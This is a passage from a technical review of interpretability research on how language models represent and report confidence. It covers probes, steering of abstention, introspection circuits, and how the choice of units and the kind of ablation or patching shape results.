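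The error-detection study compared these two kinds of information using two probes. One probe at the line break predicted the model's verdict on its answer, and the other predicted how often 20 sampled answers to the question would be right. The probes had a cosine similarity of 0.007, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical in direction. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that error detection is independent of the model's general ability to answer the question.

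Perpendicular probes are weak evidence of a distinct signal, because different directions can give similar predictions when the activations along them vary together. For example, researchers in the same study trained one verdict probe on trivia and another on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The probes' cosine similarity was only 0.13, yet the second predicted verdicts on the trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.93. The line-break activations are better evidence, because they improved predictions of whether the model would change its answer even after the researchers accounted for the sampled answers, verbal confidence, token probability and the verdict itself.

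### Steering the decision to abstain

In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They derived a steering direction for Gemma 3 27B by comparing 25 questions where it strongly favored its answer over abstaining with 25 where it favored its answer only weakly. The model answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

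Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 test questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The direction influences abstention, but this is partly because the researchers defined it by the model's preference for answering over abstaining. Adding it should therefore make abstention less likely whether or not it represents confidence in the answer. Deriving the direction from questions without an abstention option would have been a stricter test.

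As the share of questions the model answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the model gave the same answers in both conditions, about 51% of the additional ones were right, so the answers it had withheld were only a little less reliable than the ones it had given. Steering mostly changed how willing the model was to answer, much as silencing the pulvinar made monkeys opt out more often.

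This steering worked at the last token before the answer, where interventions had no effect on verbal confidence in the trivia experiments. The results differ because a multiple-choice question presents all the options before that token, so the model can choose an option or abstain there, whereas in the trivia task the answer it has to rate comes afterwards. A confidence signal may therefore have no fixed location, even within one model.

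Verbal confidence helped predict abstention alongside token probabilities, but it predicted correctness less well than they did. In Gemma, the researchers also found no further information about correctness that influenced abstention. It is therefore unclear whether what verbal confidence added to the decision was self-knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that the results fit a second-order account but do not uniquely establish one.

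### First-order signals in confidence reports

In a later paper in the series, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) examined what a first-order signal can do alone. They gave models that accept images simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had higher contrast, and measured confidence as the gap between the logits of the two possible answers.

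If this gap reflects noisy evidence, it should grow for right answers and shrink for wrong ones as the images become easier. Suppose the evidence is the true difference between the patches plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. When the true difference is 1, the evidence lies on average 1.29 from the decision boundary for right answers and 0.53 for wrong ones. When the true difference is 2, the averages are 2.06 and 0.37. For an error to occur on an easy image, the noise must push the evidence across the boundary, and it rarely pushes the evidence far past it. The logit gaps showed this pattern in all but one combination of model and visual task.

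The researchers then told a model to withhold its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It kept only 12.3% of its answers, and 99.95% of those were correct, compared with 92.2% overall. The logit gap predicted which answers it withheld, with an AUROC of 0.84. So a model can assign low confidence to its answers, and withhold them, in a way that closely follows the signal that selected them. The model applied the threshold far too strictly, though, since 91.2% of the withheld answers were right. Kumaran and colleagues now suggest that first-order and second-order confidence may coexist, with verbal reports adding further evaluation to the signal in the logits.

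Evidence from Llama models fits this idea, or an even simpler one in which reports mostly reuse the first-order signal. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identified directions that track uncertainty in the model's answer logits. These directions also transferred to stated confidence and to decisions about whether to delegate a question. Steering along them shifted delegation, while ablating them had weaker and more selective effects.

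*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, comes closest to the hypothetical ablation result. It compared Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence with the uncertainty of its answer probabilities in a separate run. The two agreed better than chance before task training and more closely after it. Training the model only to choose between answering and delegating also improved its stated confidence. Interventions on the relevant directions changed the confidence reports while largely preserving accuracy.

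That last result is weaker evidence for a separate self-knowledge mechanism than it appears on its own, because the directions for reporting confidence also lined up with the directions for certainty about the answer. The study concludes that training routes existing uncertainty signals into reports and decisions. The route is a separate part, since an experimenter can alter it without altering the answers, but the information it carries may still be first-order.

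In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary method to tie models' behaviour more closely to their internal knowledge, and the improvement carried over to settings outside the training. If training can improve a model's reports this way, poor reports beforehand are not good evidence that the model lacked the information.

### Knowledge without a report

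Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a circuit in which detection and reporting are separate stages. They added a direction for a concept, such as bread, to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The answer was yes in just under 40% of these trials, and never in trials without an injection.

Many features in the layers just after the injection respond to the added direction and suppress "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise push the model to say no. When the researchers held the gates at their no-injection level, detection reports fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The intervention removed much less of the information about the concept. When the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, it still named the right concept in 46% of trials, compared with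 58% when the gates worked normally.

Naming a concept and noticing an injection rely on largely different mechanisms, so the information that survived was not exactly what the model had stopped reporting. In another experiment that addresses this gap, adding a single learned vector to the model raised detection by about 75 percentage points for new concepts, without false alarms. The researchers infer that the model could already detect far more injections than it reported.

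An injected concept differs from a wrong answer, so this circuit may have nothing to do with confidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which the work on gates builds on, suggests that the simplest explanation of introspective abilities is a collection of narrow circuits, each serving one kind of introspection. Still, there is some evidence of a similar gap for confidence. In most of Ackerman's comparisons of the Delegate Game with stated confidence, a model's choice to answer or delegate followed the entropy of its answer probabilities more closely than its confidence ratings did.

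A similar gate could produce the hypothetical ablation result. An ablation might strengthen a late component that favours "almost certain" and leave the signal at the line break intact. To check this by patching, the experimenter runs the ablated network on a question, copies its line-break activation into the intact network's run on the same question, and reads the intact network's rating. Also copying the last answer token's activation would keep the intact network from relying on its own copy of the signal. If the ratings still separate right answers from wrong ones, the ablation probably damaged the report but not the information behind it.

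## How the choice of unit and the network's compensation shape the result

In each experiment so far, the experimenter removed or copied a unit chosen in advance: a neuron, a feature, a whole layer, or the full activation at one token. Dividing the same activations into different units can turn a failed dissociation into a clear one. The result also depends on what replaces a removed unit and how the rest of the network reacts.

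### Rotating the units until two tasks separate

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) measured how much the choice of unit matters. They trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 tasks at once, then compared two tasks that have little in common. One requires the network to output the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires it to indicate which of two stimuli is stronger.

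The network's state at any moment is a vector $\mathbf{h}$ with one entry per neuron. Saha and colleagues trained a matrix $Q$ to convert this state to new coordinates, $\mathbf{z} = Q\mathbf{h}$, with one block for each of the two tasks and a third for everything else. They trained it so that a simple readout could perform each task from its own block. To ablate a block, at every time step they computed $\mathbf{z}$, set the block to zero, converted back with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network continue.

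They tried three kinds of matrix, each less constrained than the last. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons. A rotation makes each new coordinate a mixture of neurons but keeps the axes perpendicular. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the axes.

Suppose a network has two neurons, and one task depends on $h_1 + h_2$ and the other on $h_1 - h_2$. Ablating either neuron damages both tasks, but rotating the axes by 45° gives each task its own axis. If the second task instead depends on $h_1$ alone, the two directions are only 45° apart, so aligning an axis with each requires axes that aren't perpendicular.

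Saha and colleagues scored each result with a double-dissociation index:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max(0,\; s - c)$$

Removing a block should lower accuracy on that block's task and leave accuracy on the other task unchanged. Here $s$ is the smaller of the two intended losses, and $c$ is the larger of the two unintended ones. If removing the first block lowers accuracy by 60 points on the first task and 10 on the second, and removing the second block lowers it by 50 points on the second task and 5 on the first, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

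| Units | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus and tanh functions both turn a neuron's input into its activity, but softplus activity is never negative, while tanh activity ranges from −1 to 1. In the softplus network, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Searching for a better grouping of the tanh neurons raised the index only to 0.08.

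Ablating those neurons did have an effect, but the collateral damage outweighed the selective damage, and the formula replaces negative values with zero, so the score was 0.00. A researcher who ablated only neurons would have wrongly concluded that the tanh network does not divide its work between the two tasks.

### Making the search fair

A skewed map that stretches the space enough can separate any two directions that aren't parallel. The condition number is the ratio of a map's greatest stretch to its least. It is 1 for a rotation, about 2.4 for a map that separates directions 45° apart, and about 115 for directions one degree apart. Saha and colleagues therefore limited the condition number. Without a limit, they would almost certainly find separate coordinates for answers and confidence, so the evidence has to come from how the network behaves without one of them.

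Searching for the basis that dissociates best can also inflate the result, as picking one feature out of thousands can. Saha and colleagues kept whichever version of the map did best on a rough estimate of the index, and 0.47 is the highest score across all the block sizes and condition-number limits they tried, though they measured it on 500 trials per task that they hadn't used to fit the map. With that many trials, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Choosing the best of a few dozen settings might raise the index by several hundredths, but not by 0.47.

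Their other controls are also reassuring. In ten networks that judged either motion or colour depending on a cue, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps fitted after shuffling the correct answers.

None of these controls tests the search on a network whose training had not organised the two tasks. A fully untrained network would be unsuitable because its accuracy is already at chance, but one could leave the recurrent weights random and train only the output layer, which is often enough for simple tasks. If the same search gave an index near 0.4 in that network, the separation would depend little on what the recurrent weights had learned. It would also help to choose the settings on one set of trials and report the index on another.

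The most useful control for questions about self-knowledge is a pair of tasks that share a computation. In one such pair, the first task was to compare two stimuli, and the second was the same comparison with a delay between them, which also required memory. The best index for this pair was 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network. On a first-order account, confidence similarly depends on answering, so a high index for answers and confidence, with confidence scored by AUROC, would count against that account.

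### Sparse autoencoder features and neurons

Researchers disagree about the natural unit in language models. Anthropic (2023) argued against single neurons, citing one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoder features instead.

Arora and colleagues list several problems with those features. A feature can split into narrower ones, or it can undergo absorption, in which a general feature does not activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates in its place. The features don't add up exactly to the original activation, and the remainder, called the error term, has no interpretation. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn partly different features.

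Suppose one autoencoder has a single feature for doubt about names, and ablating it lowers AUROC by 0.12. A larger autoencoder trained on the same network might have separate features for doubt about athletes, films, cities and songs, and ablating any one of them might lower AUROC by only 0.03. A researcher using the first autoencoder would report a self-knowledge feature, while a researcher using the second would find nothing remarkable. A feature can also merge two properties, such as doubt and a formal writing style, so ablating it removes both.

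In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence against neurons as the unit of analysis. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion to Inception's architecture. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

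Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a related case for language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompt, those about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and those asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

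*Part 2* found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026), points out that the companion's sparsity figures come from one model. In that model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected modules raised the loss by 2.9%. The reply tested 23 models, allowing the same increase in loss. The share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

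Others doubt the larger claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata also presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Saha and colleagues also found that rotated axes separated syntax from meaning in language models better than individual coordinates did. This doesn't settle the dispute, because they used the average output of a layer, whose coordinates are not the neurons that Arora and colleagues recommend, and they tested the separation by finding similar sentences, not by ablation. The tanh networks are a counterexample, though a very small one, to the idea that neurons are always the right unit.

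### What each view means for a one-feature ablation

If neurons are the natural units, an experimenter can ablate them without choosing a dictionary or leaving an error term behind. But a neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata's estimate that about 90% have one main function counts the two directions separately. Setting a neuron to zero on every question can therefore remove two functions. An experimenter can check for this by removing only the positive activity, then only the negative.

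Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If information about correctness is similarly distributed, ablating one neuron will rarely remove much of it. In that case, a single neuron with a large effect on confidence is more likely to be something like an entropy neuron, which changes the scale of the output.

If a network's natural units are directions that overlap across neurons, ablating a neuron removes parts of many features at once, so ablating a single feature is more precise. The result then depends on the autoencoder used to find the feature, so the experimenter should repeat the ablation with autoencoders of different sizes and from different training runs. Subtracting one feature also leaves in place the error term, which is the part of the activation the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so any confidence information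 in that term survives the ablation.

Even a well-chosen direction can be too small a unit to ablate. In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues found that the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion accounted for 77% of its variation, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a larger subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, close to chance, while accuracy on colour fell only to 84%. A feature can therefore predict errors well and have no effect when ablated, even if the network relies on the same information encoded elsewhere.

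Removing the coordinates that belonged to neither task lowered accuracy on both to about 72%. The two tasks used some separate parts and some shared ones, an arrangement that Davies said a double dissociation allows.

### When other components take over

After an ablation, the remaining components receive different inputs and respond differently, even though their weights stay the same. The unchanged weights had made subtractivity seem a safer assumption for a network than for a patient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) describes the best-known case, the Hydra effect, in which later layers of a language model compensate for the loss of an attention layer. It also cites work on nine models in which dormant backup components became active after an ablation and distorted estimates of each component's importance.

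Some compensation comes from normalisation alone, without a change in any other component. Suppose the final vector measures 6 in the direction of the correct answer, with 4 of that coming from one attention head, and 8 at right angles to that direction. Its length is 10, so after normalisation the answer's share is 0.60. Without the head, the share would be 0.20 if the network still divided by 10. But the vector's length is now only 8.2, so the share is 0.24. Normalisation has restored about a tenth of the loss.

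The size of the effect varies with the site. When Kumaran and colleagues ablated two confidence sites together in Gemma 3 27B, d′ fell by about twice the sum of the drops from ablating each one alone. This could mean that a backup became active or that two copies were there all along.

Compensation can produce a false dissociation. Suppose a component helps the network both choose an answer and judge it, and another component can replace it only in choosing. Ablating the first component then lowers AUROC but not accuracy, even though it contributed to both. Chater's example of the injured hand works the same way. To detect this, the experimenter can repeat the ablation while holding later components at their values from the intact run, as Stolfo and colleagues did with LayerNorm. If accuracy now falls, the ablated component was contributing directly to the answer and another part of the network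 had compensated for its loss. If accuracy holds, the test is inconclusive, because it misses anything the component contributes through later layers.

Compensation can also hide a dedicated mechanism. If a backup takes over computing confidence, ablating the main component changes nothing, and a search that tests components one at a time will discard it. Ablating pairs or larger groups can reveal the mechanism, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network with 1,000 candidate components has 499,500 pairs.

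### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

The result also depends on the value that replaces the removed activity. An experimenter can set a feature to zero, set it to its average, or use resampled ablation, which replaces the feature's strength with its strength on a randomly chosen question.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 on half the questions, where the model gets 90% right, and 0 on the other half, where it gets 50% right. The model reports 50% confidence plus 10 percentage points for each unit of strength. The feature has no effect on the model's answers, so overall accuracy stays at 70% even if the feature's strength is changed.

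| Ablation | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0 | 0.74 |
| Zero | 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Resampled | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

All three ablations remove the same information. But zero ablation makes the model underconfident, mean ablation leaves it perfectly calibrated, and resampling makes it too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others. The rise in calibration error to 0.20 in the original example could therefore depend entirely on the kind of ablation.

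A replacement value can also put the network in a state it never normally reaches, which Arora and colleagues give as a risk of zero ablation. In the example, however, zero is a normal value for the feature, and the average, 2, never occurs. For an attention head that always produces some output, zero may be less normal than the average. Resampling uses only values that the component produces, but it can pair them with inputs that wouldn't normally produce them, such as a strong signal for a familiar name on a question about an invented person. Later layers were not trained on such conflicts, so their response may be weak evidence of what the component normally does.

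Skewed axes have the same problem. In the two-neuron example where one task depends on $h_1 + h_2$ and the other on $h_1$, suppose the neurons' activities are 0.6 and 0.2. Setting the sum to zero while preserving $h_1$ changes them to 0.6 and −0.6. If the two activities always have the same sign in normal use, the dissociation depends on a state the network never produces.

A dissociation that appears under all three kinds of ablation is more convincing than one that appears under only one. The experimenter can also check whether the activations in later layers stay within their usual range.

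### Where patching and ablation disagree

Patching avoids some of these problems because it copies an activation from a real run, but it also measures something different. Khemais proves this for a simplified network in which each component adds a fixed direction, in varying amounts, to a total that determines the output. Let $\alpha_i$ be the amount that component $i$ adds and $\beta_i$ its effect on the output per unit. Patching the component from question A into question B changes the output by

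$$\beta_i\,(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B))$$

while setting it to zero on question B changes the output by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$. Patching therefore measures the difference between two questions, and ablation measures how much the component contributes to one of them.

Suppose a model reports that it is sure when the total is above zero. On an easy question, two components each add 1, for a total of 2. On a hard question, each adds −0.5, for a total of −1. Patching either component's value from the easy question into the hard one raises the total to 0.5, so the model reports that it is sure. Ablating either component on the hard question, which sets its value to 0, raises the total only to −0.5, so the report doesn't change. Patching suggests that each component controls confidence, while ablation suggests that neither matters. The other component's value stays the same in both tests, so compensation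 doesn't explain the difference.

Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list of keys. A marker showed whether the query was the key itself or a coded version that had to be decoded first. At one site, patching between the two formats changed the answer in 17 of 20 test pairs, but after ablation the network still answered 57% of the affected queries correctly. The disagreement is only partial, since the ablation did cause many errors. Nearly all of them came from reading a coded key literally, so the network had lost the decoding step but could still look up values.

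Without one attention head, another of these networks got 96% of coded queries right but wrongly decoded 93% of plain ones. Without that head and the MLP layer in the same block, it got 99.7% of plain queries right but read 98% of coded ones literally. The head can't be a module for plain queries, even though these results look like an excellent double dissociation, because the network handles plain queries almost perfectly when both components are removed. The head was part of the mechanism for choosing between two rules, and which rule the network used depended on how much of that mechanism was missing. Only one of the five networks showed both patterns, but the result is a reason to test larger ablations that contain the chosen component.

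In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) also looked for the disagreement between patching and ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model trained on ordinary language. The model uses the tested circuit to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The two methods disagreed in most of the five versions of the task, but not clearly in all of them.

Patching only part of an activation can create an effect through a route the network doesn't normally use. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the model is sure and −1 when it is unsure, but later layers ignore it. A second coordinate is always 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. If an experimenter patches only the component along the diagonal between these coordinates, from a sure case into an unsure one, the unsure state changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model's report changes because the second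 coordinate has moved, which never happens in normal use. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this particular artefact in their swaps by copying the whole activation.

### Several explanations of one network

Even when every intervention works as intended, the results may fit more than one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

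They first looked for circuits that could compute XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then started from two candidate algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A". For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps, meaning that changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the steps. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in all.

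First-order and second-order accounts of confidence could be indistinguishable in the same way if the experiments only test whether each can be mapped onto the network. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more here because the competing explanations differ on whether confidence has its own signal. XOR has only four input combinations, so an experimenter has few ways to rule out explanations. A language model allows far more varied tests, but it also has far more possible circuits.

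### What the same methods find in untrained networks

A method may also produce a plausible explanation of a network that has learned nothing. The dead-salmon paper by Méloux and colleagues reviews cases in which sparse autoencoders, probes and circuit searches produced convincing results on networks with random weights. For sparse autoencoders, one possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve. An autoencoder trained on a random network might therefore find a feature for rare names, and that feature could predict which questions a trained model would get wrong.

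This makes an untrained network a useful control for the feature search. The experimenter can run the same search on the trained and untrained networks and compare how well the best feature from each predicts the trained model's errors on new questions. If the two features predict them equally well, the trained model's feature probably reflects the questions more than anything the model learned about its own answers.

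Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a very low bar and recommend comparisons with meaningful alternatives. For self-knowledge, one such alternative would be agents like Phua's whose confidence comes directly from their action scores, provided the experimenter searches them with the same units, kinds of ablation and number of attempts as the network under study.
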